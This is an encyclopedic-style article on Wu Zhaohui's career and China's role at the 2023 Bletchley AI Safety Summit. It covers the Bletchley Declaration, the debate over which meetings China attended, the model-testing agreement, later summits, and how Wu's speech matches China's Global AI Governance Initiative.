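# Wu Zhaohui, China's representative at the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit

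## Wu's career and the powers of each post

Wu Zhaohui (吴朝晖, born in 1966) is a Chinese computer scientist who has worked mainly as an administrator for most of the past two decades, first at a university and then in the state's science system. Outside China, Wu is known mostly for leading the Chinese delegation to the AI Safety Summit, a two-day intergovernmental meeting on risks from advanced AI that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China joined the Bletchley Declaration there, a non-binding statement on those risks. The summit dealt with frontier AI, which the British organisers defined as general-purpose models that could do a wide variety of tasks and matched or exceeded the most advanced models then in existence. Under this definition, a model stops counting as frontier once newer ones surpass it. Governments single out frontier models because many of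 the catastrophic risks under discussion, such as AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure or a loss of human control, come from the most advanced systems in particular, as *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains.

Wu went to Bletchley as a vice minister of science and technology. The title's significance depends on what a vice minister can decide and how Wu became one.

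### Zhejiang University and membership of the academy

Wu entered Zhejiang University, in the eastern city of Hangzhou, in 1984, took a doctorate in computer science there in 1993 and stayed on, becoming a professor. A professor chooses a research group's topics and trainees but has no public authority. Wu's best-known subject is cyborg intelligence, which joins living brains and computers into one system. Wu was also chief scientist of a project under the 973 Program, a national scheme for basic research, and an information-technology expert for the 863 Program, its counterpart for high technology. The Ministry of Science and Technology ran both programs, so Wu had experience of receiving its grants long before joining it. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' official biography, *WU Zhaohui* (2024), lists second prizes in two national science awards.

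Wu moved into administration in 2007 as assistant to the president of Zhejiang University, then held two vice-presidential posts and was president from 2015 to 2022. Under Chinese law, a public university's Communist Party committee, rather than its president, decides strategy, senior appointments and other major questions. The president runs teaching and research, hires staff, and draws up and carries out the budget. Zhejiang is one of roughly thirty universities whose presidents rank as vice ministers, which matters for judging Wu's later moves.

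The Chinese Academy of Sciences elected Wu a member in 2017. Membership is separate from the job Wu took at the academy in 2024. The academy elects distinguished scientists as members and also runs a large network of research institutes with their own staff. It describes membership as the highest academic title the state confers in science and technology. Elections take place every two years, and membership lasts for life. Members help choose new members and advise the government on scientific questions, but they need not work for the academy, and the title alone gives them no control over its institutes or money.

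At about the same time, Wu became an alternate member of the Party's 19th Central Committee, and he remained one in the 20th, which took office in October 2022. The Central Committee is the body of a few hundred senior officials that meets roughly once a year to endorse the leadership's main decisions. Alternates attend and may speak but do not vote.

### What a vice minister of science could decide

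Wu became a vice minister at the Ministry of Science and Technology in November 2022. The ministry deals with AI mainly by funding research and writing rules for how researchers conduct it. The funding role dates from July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan to make China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030 and put the ministry in charge of coordinating the work. The ministry set up an office with other government bodies to do this, and began regular rounds of grants for projects ranging from basic theory to chips.

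The ministry's first texts on ethics were non-binding. An expert committee it had convened published governance principles in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021. The norms already included keeping AI under human control at all times and ensuring that people could stop a system while it runs, but they carried no penalties.

In autumn 2023, during Wu's time at the ministry, it and nine other bodies, including the academy, issued firmer rules in the form of trial measures on ethics review, which took effect on 1 December. An institution whose work in AI, medicine or the life sciences touches on sensitive ethical questions must set up a committee of at least seven people to review projects before they start. Outside experts then conduct a second review of projects on a short list of riskier work. The list covers algorithms able to sway public opinion, highly autonomous decision systems where safety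 or health is at stake, and human–machine systems with a strong effect on behaviour, emotions or health. The last entry is very close to cyborg intelligence, but that is not enough to conclude that Wu drafted it, because the measures name ministries rather than individuals, and vice ministers divide a ministry's departments among themselves.

By then the ministry had lost many of its responsibilities. In March 2023 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council published a plan to reorganise Party and state bodies, and the science ministry was one of its main targets. Policy on high-tech industry and oversight of the national high-tech zones moved to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, farm technology to the agriculture ministry, and the recruitment of foreign experts to the human resources ministry. The science ministry also stopped reviewing and managing individual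 research projects, which specialist agencies now do under its supervision.

The leadership placed a new Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, above the ministry to set strategy, and moved the national committee on science ethics under the commission. The ministry's staff serve as the commission's office and prepare its decisions, which arguably strengthened the ministry, but the commission makes those decisions. For AI, the ministry's loss of industrial policy probably mattered more, since companies build most of China's leading models.

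Several other bodies had, and have, a larger say over those companies:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has the most direct hold on AI products. It led the rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, under which a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The science ministry was one of six co-signers.
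- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, steers investment, including investment in computing centres.
- The Foreign Ministry handles AI in diplomacy, and in October 2023 it published the Global AI Governance Initiative, the statement of China's position that Wu would take to Bletchley two weeks later.

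People outside the ministries also influence policy. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main channels for policy ideas in China, often with direct access to senior leaders. Their example is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of well-connected experts launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its address is at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and it draws on universities, government-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry. Its main function so far is to represent China in international discussions of AI. It does not test models, although some of its member institutions do. One of its leading figures is Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who had earlier chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. An adviser like Xue may well have had more influence on questions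 of AI risk than a vice minister.

Wu was also one of several vice ministers within the ministry. A Chinese minister is responsible for the whole ministry, and the vice ministers assist. The minister at the time of the summit, Yin Hejun, had been in office for about a week. Wu had peers in other agencies as well. *China's State Council appoints new officials*, a Xinhua notice of 17 May 2024, names a new vice minister of science and technology in the same short list as a new deputy head of the planning agency and a new deputy director of the internet regulator.

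A vice minister in Wu's position could oversee the programmes in an assigned portfolio, help write research rules, and present abroad a position that the wider government had agreed. Wu could not approve or block an AI model, order a company to test one, or bind China to a treaty. His authority was enough for a meeting that produced a non-binding declaration, but it was a small share of the power over Chinese AI.

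### The move to the academy in 2024

Wu was vice minister for about seventeen months, until the State Council named Wu vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences on 11 April 2024. Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints new officials* (2024) gave no reason for the change. At the same time, the State Council made Long Teng, until then president of the Beijing Institute of Technology, a vice minister of science and technology. Long came to the ministry from running a university, as Wu had in 2022.

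Wu's move from vice minister to vice president of the academy was a promotion in rank, though the titles alone might suggest a step down or sideways. Wu also became deputy secretary of the academy's Party leading group, the committee of senior officials through which the Party directs a state institution. *Brief Introduction of Wu Zhaohui, Newly Appointed Vice President* (2024), a notice in the academy's journal, gives the rank as "Minister Level" in its full title, and the official biography also calls the position ministerial-level. Wu's two previous jobs, university president and vice minister, were both one grade lower.

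The academy's *Leadership* page places Wu directly after its president, Hou Jianguo, and ahead of four other vice presidents (Zhou Qi, Wang Keqiang, Ding Chibiao and He Hongping). All four belong to the Party leading group, but the academy lists only Wu as deputy secretary and as holding ministerial rank. That makes Wu in effect the academy's second-ranking official. Yin Hejun had held the same two posts before leaving for the ministry.

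The move probably took Wu further from power over AI policy, however. The academy carries out research and advises the government. It can join in issuing rules, as it did with the ethics measures of 2023, but it does not regulate companies. It also does not set its research agenda alone. In July 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told members of China's two national academies, of sciences and of engineering, to carry out in full the Party leadership's arrangements for science and technology, according to the headline of Xinhua's (新华社) report, *全力抓好党中央关于科技事业各项部署的落实 加快推进高水平科技自立自强* (2026).

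Wu's responsibilities within the academy are less clear, because the official biography lists Wu's titles but no portfolio. News reports of Wu's activities suggest a focus on Party organisation and general management. In the first weeks at the academy, Wu toured its institutes in southern China, as the Guangzhou branch's newsletter, *湾区之声* (2024), reported on 1 June. That August, the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that Wu had chaired an academy-wide session at which Hou explained the results of a Central Committee meeting.

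On 13 November 2026 Hou again lectured on a Central Committee meeting, this one about discipline within the Party, and Wu again chaired. China Science Daily (中国科学报) reported in *中国科学院举行学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神宣讲报告会* (2026) that Wu told the institutes to spread study of the decisions quickly, stay strict on corruption, and tie Party work more closely to research. The newspaper gave Wu's titles as vice president and deputy Party secretary, so Wu still held both posts then.

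The academy has meanwhile become a considerable developer of AI, though mostly people other than Wu present that work. Its main project is Panshi ("bedrock"), a large AI model for scientific research first released in July 2025. Liu and Fan (刘 and 樊, 2026) covered the launch of version 2.0 in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 in *磐石·科学基础大模型2.0持续探索科学智能新范式*. The developers had built 8 million examples of scientific reasoning, across more than 200 research tasks, to train the model to argue from chains of evidence. Zeng Dajun, deputy director of the academy's Institute of Automation, leads the team. Zhao (赵, 2026) reported in *“磐石”1周年* that a colleague of Zeng's told the launch audience that Panshi clearly beat general models such as GPT-5.5 on most of about 60 specialist tests. More than 50 of the academy's institutes use Panshi.

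On 29 September 2026, Zhou Qi presented the academy's new programme for frontier science, which uses AI-assisted research as one of its tools, according to Xinhua's *CAS launches program for breakthroughs at science frontiers* (2026). None of this proves that Wu has no role in the academy's AI work, since a senior official can supervise a project for years without appearing at its launch.

On 8 June 2026, the Party leading group held a study session on Wu's old research field, brain–computer interfaces, which link the nervous system directly to a machine. Two of the academy's scientists, Zheng Hairong and Zhao Zhengtuo, briefed the group on the state of the field, and Wu was among the leaders who spoke in the discussion. China Science Daily's report, *中国科学院党组召开理论学习中心组集体学习会学习脑机接口领域前沿发展态势* (2026), includes Hou's conclusions but not Wu's remarks. Hou said the academy should concentrate on underlying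 principles and shared technologies, pool its research teams, and consider setting up degree programmes in the subject. Hou also asked for stronger ethical oversight and clearer standards to prevent hidden risks.

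## China's part in the summit and the Declaration

### The invitation and the delegation

Britain made its invitation to China public in September 2023, when relations between the two countries were poor after several security rows, including one over the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. The Independent reported that the government had invited China anyway because of its standing as a technology superpower. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) pointed out that the government's foreign policy review of that year called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge" but also allowed for constructive relations.

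Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to Sunak asking him to reconsider China's invitation and to work on AI with Britain's allies, not with "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". Sunak replied in a speech on 26 October that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. His argument was that a statement on the most advanced models would mean little without one of the two countries that build most of them. The organisers more or less accepted both points, since they let China into the general discussions but kept it out of those that touched on security.

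A source told Reuters that the British government had also had a big internal discussion about whether to invite any Chinese officials, and that leaving China out had come to look counter-productive (Chen and Goh, 2023, *China to send tech vice minister to global AI summit in Britain*). According to the same source, Britain initially invited President Xi Jinping. China sent Wu, a vice minister, instead, though several G7 leaders also did not attend.

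Sunak's two representatives for the summit, the technology investor Matt Clifford and the civil servant Jonathan Black, visited Beijing during the preparations. Clifford later told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he had done a lot of work with the Chinese government before the summit (*Oral evidence*, 2023). China accepted only in the last full week of October. On 30 October, two days before the opening, Chatham House still thought China might pull out, partly because the United States had just tightened its controls on chip exports.

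One of Chen and Goh's sources said Wu's delegation also included foreign ministry officials and people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees separates them, with China among the governments, Alibaba and Tencent among the companies, and the academy under academia and civil society. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive, Brian Tse, attended, is in the same group as the academy. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* calls all four organisations non-governmental, although the academy is a state body. The British list suggests that the four had their own seats, so there is no reason to assume that Wu spoke for the companies or that they had agreed to anything China's government agreed to.

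### The first day

Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, opened the summit on 1 November. The opening session included comments by countries at the frontier of AI development, and Wu spoke in it to promote China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A photograph published with NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* shows Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, listening to him. The shared stage was the most photographed moment of China's visit because Raimondo's department ran the US chip controls.

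The roughly 150 participants then split into roundtables. Four dealt with risks: misuse of frontier models, unpredictable jumps in what they can do, loss of human control, and harm to society, such as election disruption and bias. Another four dealt with what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do about these risks. Chinese delegates joined discussions of AI safety and planned bilateral talks with other countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. Clifford told MPs that China was "fully included" in the first day. He would not describe individual delegations' contributions to the closed sessions, so Wu's speech and the delegation's press statements are the main public evidence of what China argued at Bletchley.

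### What the Declaration commits its parties to

On the same day, the UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which the parties accept three main points about frontier AI.

The Declaration's first point is that the risk from AI is real and could be very large. The parties see two routes to harm, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model might pursue something other than what people want. They are most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". One reason they give is that nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict.

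The parties also agree that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other measures. They only "encourage" developers to be transparent, as the context allows, about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

On cooperation, governments promise to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies in their own countries. But they recognise that their approaches may differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so a government can endorse the whole text without changing its domestic rules. The governments also support an international research network on frontier safety and look forward to meeting again in 2024.

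Clifford told MPs that the Declaration was a communiqué, not a treaty, so it created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement. It has no risk thresholds, no deadlines apart from the next meeting, and no way to check what anyone does.

China probably conceded little by agreeing to the Declaration. Its Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for human control of AI, risk-based testing, and joint work against misuse by terrorists, as Concordia AI noted at the time. The Declaration also addressed developing countries and the digital divide, which are standard Chinese themes. Still, it was the first time China and the United States had endorsed a common account of what frontier AI is and why it could be dangerous. Clifford said the definition of frontier AI had been contentious at first, and that the organisers had to keep the text "relatively high-level" to find common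 ground.

### Who joined, and whether Wu signed

Reports give the number of parties as either 28 or 29, depending on how they count the European Union. The 29 entries on the official list of "countries represented" are 28 countries and the EU. A government statement in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) counts 28 governments as signatories, while *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) counts 29 countries. *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) counts the EU separately. New Zealand was on the British list of confirmed attendees the day before the summit but was not among the original parties. It joined in October 2024, bringing the current total to 29 countries, not including the EU.

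China was certainly a party to the Declaration, but how it agreed is less clear because people use the word "signed" loosely. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said that every nation represented had signed, and Clifford used the same word. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), a more careful document, says the countries "agreed to" the Declaration. The Chinese press is also inconsistent. The headline of Huanqiu's *首个全球性AI声明* says China signed, but the article says the participating countries reached the Declaration jointly. Xinhua's report on the delegation's first day does not mention the Declaration.

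The published text lists the countries but has no signatures or ministers' names. Huanqiu also reports that Donelan announced the Declaration during the opening session. If that is right, governments had settled the wording before the summit opened, as they usually do with a communiqué. Most likely, China's government told the organisers that it accepted the text, and "signed" is shorthand for this. Wu led the delegation when China joined, but none of these accounts describes him personally signing anything.

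### Where Wu was on the second day

Wu did not appear in public on 2 November, and the first journalists to cover the day took this to mean that China had no part in it. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters that Chinese representatives "were not included in the second day of talks". The Guardian reported only that Britain had not invited Chinese officials to the more sensitive discussions.

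On 3 November China's science ministry told Reuters that Wu had been present on the Thursday. Reuters headlined its story *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, but the opening sentence refers to a "top-level ministerial meeting", which could be a different meeting. A British government spokesperson declined to comment on the participation of individual countries. When asked why Wu had been missing from the public events, the Chinese ministry told Reuters to ask the British organisers.

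Reuters gave some possible reasons for Britain's silence. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had told Bloomberg TV on the Wednesday that some sessions were for "like-minded countries working together" and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. Britain may also have wanted to show a united front, since China had not backed that day's agreement on testing models. Protocol could also have been a factor, because Wu was junior to the other participants, who included the US vice president and the president of the European Commission. When a journalist asked Sunak why China had been excluded, he did not answer directly and said that he had got the outcome he wanted.

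Clifford cleared up most of this when he appeared before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November. He said that two meetings had run in parallel on the Thursday. Sunak chaired one on security cooperation, for like-minded countries only. Donelan chaired the other. Britain had invited ministers from all 28 countries to it, and China took part.

Clifford had helped to organise the summit and had an interest in making it look harmonious, but other evidence fits his account. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme, published on 16 October, already scheduled Sunak to meet "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while Donelan reconvened her international counterparts. China had not yet accepted its invitation, so the separate meetings cannot have been a response to a quarrel at Bletchley. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks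 at first AI safety summit* (2023), a preview of the second day, does not list China among the governments due in Sunak's session. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, an American think tank's analysis of the next summit, treats it as established that Britain had kept China to the ministers' meeting.

CGTN's *Chinese vice science minister leads delegation to AI Summit in UK* (2023) describes Wu's delegation as attending on both Wednesday and Thursday, but this is weaker evidence of attendance than it seems. CGTN last updated the page at 16:21 on the Thursday. If that is Beijing time, it was still early morning in England, and CGTN was describing the schedule rather than something that had already happened.

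Wu was therefore very probably at Bletchley on the second day, attending Donelan's meeting but not Sunak's. The first Reuters report was right about the leaders' talks but wrong about the day as a whole. The Guardian's narrower version appears correct, as does the Chinese ministry's statement if it referred to the ministers' meeting.

At Donelan's meeting, ministers also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, and China was among the supporting countries, though the argument over attendance rather obscured this agreement. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would lead the writing, and each country would nominate experts to an advisory panel. Sunak compared the idea to the UN's climate panel. The report would summarise existing research without making policy recommendations, which must have made it easier for governments with very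 different policies to support. For China it was a more practical commitment than the Declaration, because it involved naming experts and taking part in continuing work.

### The testing agreement

Sunak's meeting produced the testing agreement. Until then, only the companies had tested new models for safety, which Clifford told MPs he thought was inadequate. He said a private company does not know enough about the most serious cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. He also said growing competition would put companies under pressure to cut testing short, because testing delays a model's release to customers.

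Under the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluators test frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. The tests would focus on dangers to national security, public safety and society. The governments planned to work towards common methods and to share results with other countries where the model would be used, if it was safe to do so. Britain contributed its new AI Safety Institute, which was to have its tests ready for the models expected in 2024.

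The ten countries that joined the agreement, along with the EU, were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. No Chinese company joined, although Alibaba and Tencent had been on the summit's attendee list. The agreement was no more binding than the Declaration, and Clifford conceded that the parties could in theory withdraw the next day. He said that Britain was asking only for access to the models in the form that the public would have, not for their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

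The science ministry would not tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the proposal. According to Clifford, nobody had asked China to agree. He told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the organisers had decided early on that it was "never going to be appropriate" to discuss this kind of testing with China, and that there had been no disagreement about it. His main reason was jurisdiction. He said Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China, so neither side's regulators needed access to the other's models. He added that the testing was intrusive and relied on long-standing cooperation between security services.

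The point about security is the more convincing of the two. It is hard to imagine British and Chinese intelligence agencies sharing findings on how well a model helps with a cyberattack. The point about jurisdiction works for a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers, but much less well for a model whose weights anyone can download, because people can use it outside the market its maker serves. Aaron Bell, one of the MPs, raised a related doubt, saying that the separation of the two markets could change. Clifford answered that China already had stricter controls on its AI companies than any Western country, partly for political reasons, and that the two sides' testing standards might converge even if they never shared a testing regime.

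China's absence from the testing agreement therefore mostly shows how far Britain was willing to include China, and is poor evidence of what China thought about testing.

### Later summits and the dialogue with Britain

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The list of participants in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes China among the governments but does not name delegates. It also includes Concordia AI, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Wu was by then a vice president, but does not indicate that he attended.

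The organisers of the AI Seoul Summit again held separate meetings for leaders and ministers, and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting. China did not sign the text from either meeting. The leaders met online and adopted the Seoul Declaration, which ten countries and the EU signed. The ministers met in person the next day, and 27 countries and the EU signed their statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

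The main change from Bletchley, where China had supported everything the broader group produced, was that China attended the Seoul summit but did not join the ministers' statement, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported. The statement was also more demanding than the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers undertook to work out together when a model's risks count as severe, for instance when it can evade human oversight, and to develop common guidelines for testing. This moved towards the subject that Britain had reserved for like-minded countries six months before. That may be why China stayed out, though other parts of the statement could equally have been the reason.

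Clifford had told MPs that South Korea and France had both taken on the summit as a meeting about AI safety. But France called its event, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and gave it a much wider agenda. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. China's representative in Paris was Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier, whose rank was well above Wu's at the time of Bletchley. China joined the main Paris declaration, on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not, according to a headline on the website of Tsinghua University's AI governance institute. Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit fifteen months earlier.

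Britain and China also held a direct dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, chaired it with Chris Jones of the British Foreign Office. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) reports a dialogue in Beijing on 20 May 2026, with the same two chairs and the same four other Chinese agencies. This could be a second round, but the details match so closely that it could also be the 2025 meeting reported under the wrong year.

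On either date, the foreign ministry led for China. Wu had led at Bletchley, but this time his old ministry only sent officials, as did the planning agency, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. By August 2026 Sun had a formal title for this work, and addressed a UN meeting in Xi'an as the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs.

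## What Wu said at Bletchley

Reporters quoted Wu's speech in the opening session from the summit's official English translation, and there seems to be no published transcript in Chinese or English. Henshall's article for TIME links to a YouTube video of the session. The printed record consists of roughly ten sentences and phrases that reporters took down that day, plus summaries in Chinese state media.

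Wu said that leaps in AI would bring benefits but that a lack of transparency, among other problems, would create "challenges in ethics", according to DatacenterDynamics. Satariano and Specia, in *Global leaders warn AI could cause ‘catastrophic’ harm*, quote Wu calling AI "uncertain, unexplainable" and report that he said it lacked transparency. The longest run of quotations is in *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), a Reuters story carried by the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK. Wu promises a "people-centred approach" to AI, provided it protects "social security" (meaning the safety of society). He also calls for testing by risk level, human control, and using AI itself to prevent risks. Coulter, Sandle and James, also writing for Reuters, quote Wu on equal rights and open source. Gale and Xing (2023), in *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway*, report that Wu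 also asked for developing countries to have more say in global AI governance.

The exact English depends a good deal on the interpreter and the reporters' notes, so it would be unwise to base an argument on a single word of the translation. In the Reuters report by Coulter and colleagues, Wu offers to contribute to "an international mechanism with global participation in governance framework", which is barely grammatical. NBC DFW, quoting the same official translation, has a mechanism and, separately, a governance framework "based on wide consensus". Xinhua's summary has the same two items, so Reuters probably ran them together.

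Xinhua also reports remarks that the Western press left out. The delegation asked countries to give development and security equal weight, and offered to work with others on China's Global Development, Global Security and Global Civilization Initiatives, which are broader foreign policy programmes. Xinhua attributes these remarks to the delegation, so Wu may not have made them on stage.

### The match with the Global AI Governance Initiative

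China had launched the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, at a Beijing forum for countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), an official English text, contains eleven recommendations. Five of Wu's reported points have close counterparts in the text.

| Subject | Wu's speech, official translation | The Initiative, English text |
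|---|---|---|
| Equal rights | Countries "regardless of their size and scale have equal rights to develop and use AI" | The same rights for all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system" |
| Open source | "make AI technologies available to the public on open source terms" | "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms" |
| Testing | "establish a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" | "promote the establishment of a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" |
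| Human control | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | The same words, addressed to "R&D entities" |
| AI against AI risks | "encourage the use of AI technology to prevent risks" | "encourage the use of AI technologies to prevent AI risks" |

The interpreter most likely had the Initiative's published English, or a script based on it, because someone working by ear would be unlikely to use so many of the same phrases by chance. The wording on open-source AI also supports this. In the Foreign Ministry's Chinese text, China only "encourages" (鼓励) the world to open-source AI technology, but the official English and the translation of Wu's remarks both use "call for".

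Chinese state television had also reported in advance that Wu was expected to stress the Initiative's importance and reflect the concerns of the Global South (cited in Xing, 2023, *China takes safety initiative at AI summit in England*).

The speech is therefore good evidence of what the Chinese government wanted to say at Bletchley, but very weak evidence of what Wu believed. He may have agreed with all of it, but another vice minister would probably have given much the same speech.

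Of Wu's remarks, the description of AI as uncertain and unexplainable is the most likely to be his own. It is not in the Initiative, and a computer scientist might well put it that way. But the Initiative mentions "unpredictable risks" and asks developers to make AI easier to explain, so a ministry speechwriter could have derived the phrase from it without Wu's help.

The reported extracts also lack the Initiative's sharpest passage, which comes directly after the lines on equal rights and open source. In it, China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The Chinese text is harsher because it twice describes such obstruction as malicious (恶意), a word missing from the English. The extracts also don't mention respect for national sovereignty, restraint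 in military AI, or a new international institution under the United Nations, all of which are in the Initiative.

Reporters may have heard these points and chosen not to quote them, but that seems unlikely for the passage on coercive measures. The press was looking for friction between China and the United States, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was on the stage, so an attack on American chip controls would have been an obvious quote. Xinhua had no obvious reason to tone the speech down, and its summary doesn't include the passage either. Wu probably left it out and presented only the cooperative parts of a document that also criticizes the United States, Britain's closest ally.

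### Equal rights and the American chip controls

The complaint was largely about chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the best ones to China. The rule applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and so stayed within the rule.

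On 17 October 2023 the department dropped the limit on connection speed, which brought both chips under the controls. It also tightened the rules on resale and on chipmaking equipment. Henshall reports that China's foreign ministry accused the United States of violating the principles of competition and a market economy.

Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall that Wu had alluded to these controls by saying that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. TIME prints that sentence in quotation marks, but in Coulter and colleagues' report it is the reporters' paraphrase, and the words they quote are about "equal rights". If anything, the quoted words support Drexel's reading better, since hardly anyone denies that China may develop AI, and its grievance is that other countries can buy chips that it cannot.

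The timing fits Drexel's reading less well. The United States announced the new rules one day before China launched the Initiative, which already contained the sentence on equal rights. Officials are unlikely to have drafted and cleared that text overnight, so the sentence was probably not a reply to the new rules, though it could easily refer to the dispute that began in 2022. It was also addressed to developing countries. For those with no AI industry, equal rights have less to do with access to the H800 than with training, money and a say in rules that others write.

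The Chinese argument has some merit. The same chips train military systems and models for hospitals and weather forecasting, so a rule that covers a whole country restricts all of these users. Drexel is deeply sceptical of cooperation with Beijing, yet he described American policy to Henshall as "something close to economic war". Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative saw reasons to doubt that export restrictions would be enough to govern AI.

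American officials reply that they cannot keep a chip out of military hands once it is in China. Others worry about the state's civilian uses of AI. Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China used its advanced work on computer vision for surveillance at home, which might conflict with values it endorses in international agreements. A right to develop AI also needs stated limits. Trager's model for cooperation between rivals was the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy but subjects countries without nuclear weapons to inspection. Neither Wu's reported remarks nor the Initiative contains such a bargain.

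Xi Jinping returned to the argument on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI" and against "overstretching the national security concept". This was close to the complaint missing from Wu's reported remarks, although Chen, Hall and Baptista noted for Reuters that Xi did not name the United States. Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years and promised 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system.

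Around the conference, 29 countries signed up to the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai. In *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, described it as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Washington had its own statement, backed by 35 countries, and Chen and colleagues report that only Kazakhstan was on both lists.

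Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, thinks outsiders should take the offer seriously. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the speech, Costigan argues that it will probably be influential in countries without frontier laboratories, which is most of the world. But Costigan doubts that China would put equality ahead of its political preferences. Taiwan, for example, is building a language model on its own data to depend less on Chinese ones, and it is hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

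### Open-source terms

Anyone may use, study and change open-source software. Open-sourcing an AI model usually means publishing its weights, though developers often keep the training data private. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model without the developer's permission.

The case for publishing AI models is strongest for those who could never build a frontier model. A university or small company can adapt a published model for a fraction of the cost of training one, run it in a local language, and keep its data on its own machines. Outside researchers can also look for faults that the developer missed.

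The worry is misuse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this, and users can cheaply retrain the model to remove its safeguards. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. In late 2023 the danger lay mostly in future models, whose publication would be just as irreversible.

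Western governments had not settled how to treat open models when Wu spoke. Two days before the summit, President Biden had ordered a study of the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. France was home to Mistral AI, which published its models. In the weeks after the summit, France joined Germany and Italy in resisting strict European rules for makers of general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts open models from some duties unless they pose systemic risks.

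Drexel told Henshall that Wu had defended an approach that benefits China. This was clearly true in 2023, when Chinese developers could build on models that Meta and others had published while American controls limited their supply of chips. That doesn't make Wu's argument wrong, since poorer countries also benefited from the published models, but China gave up little by calling for openness at the time.

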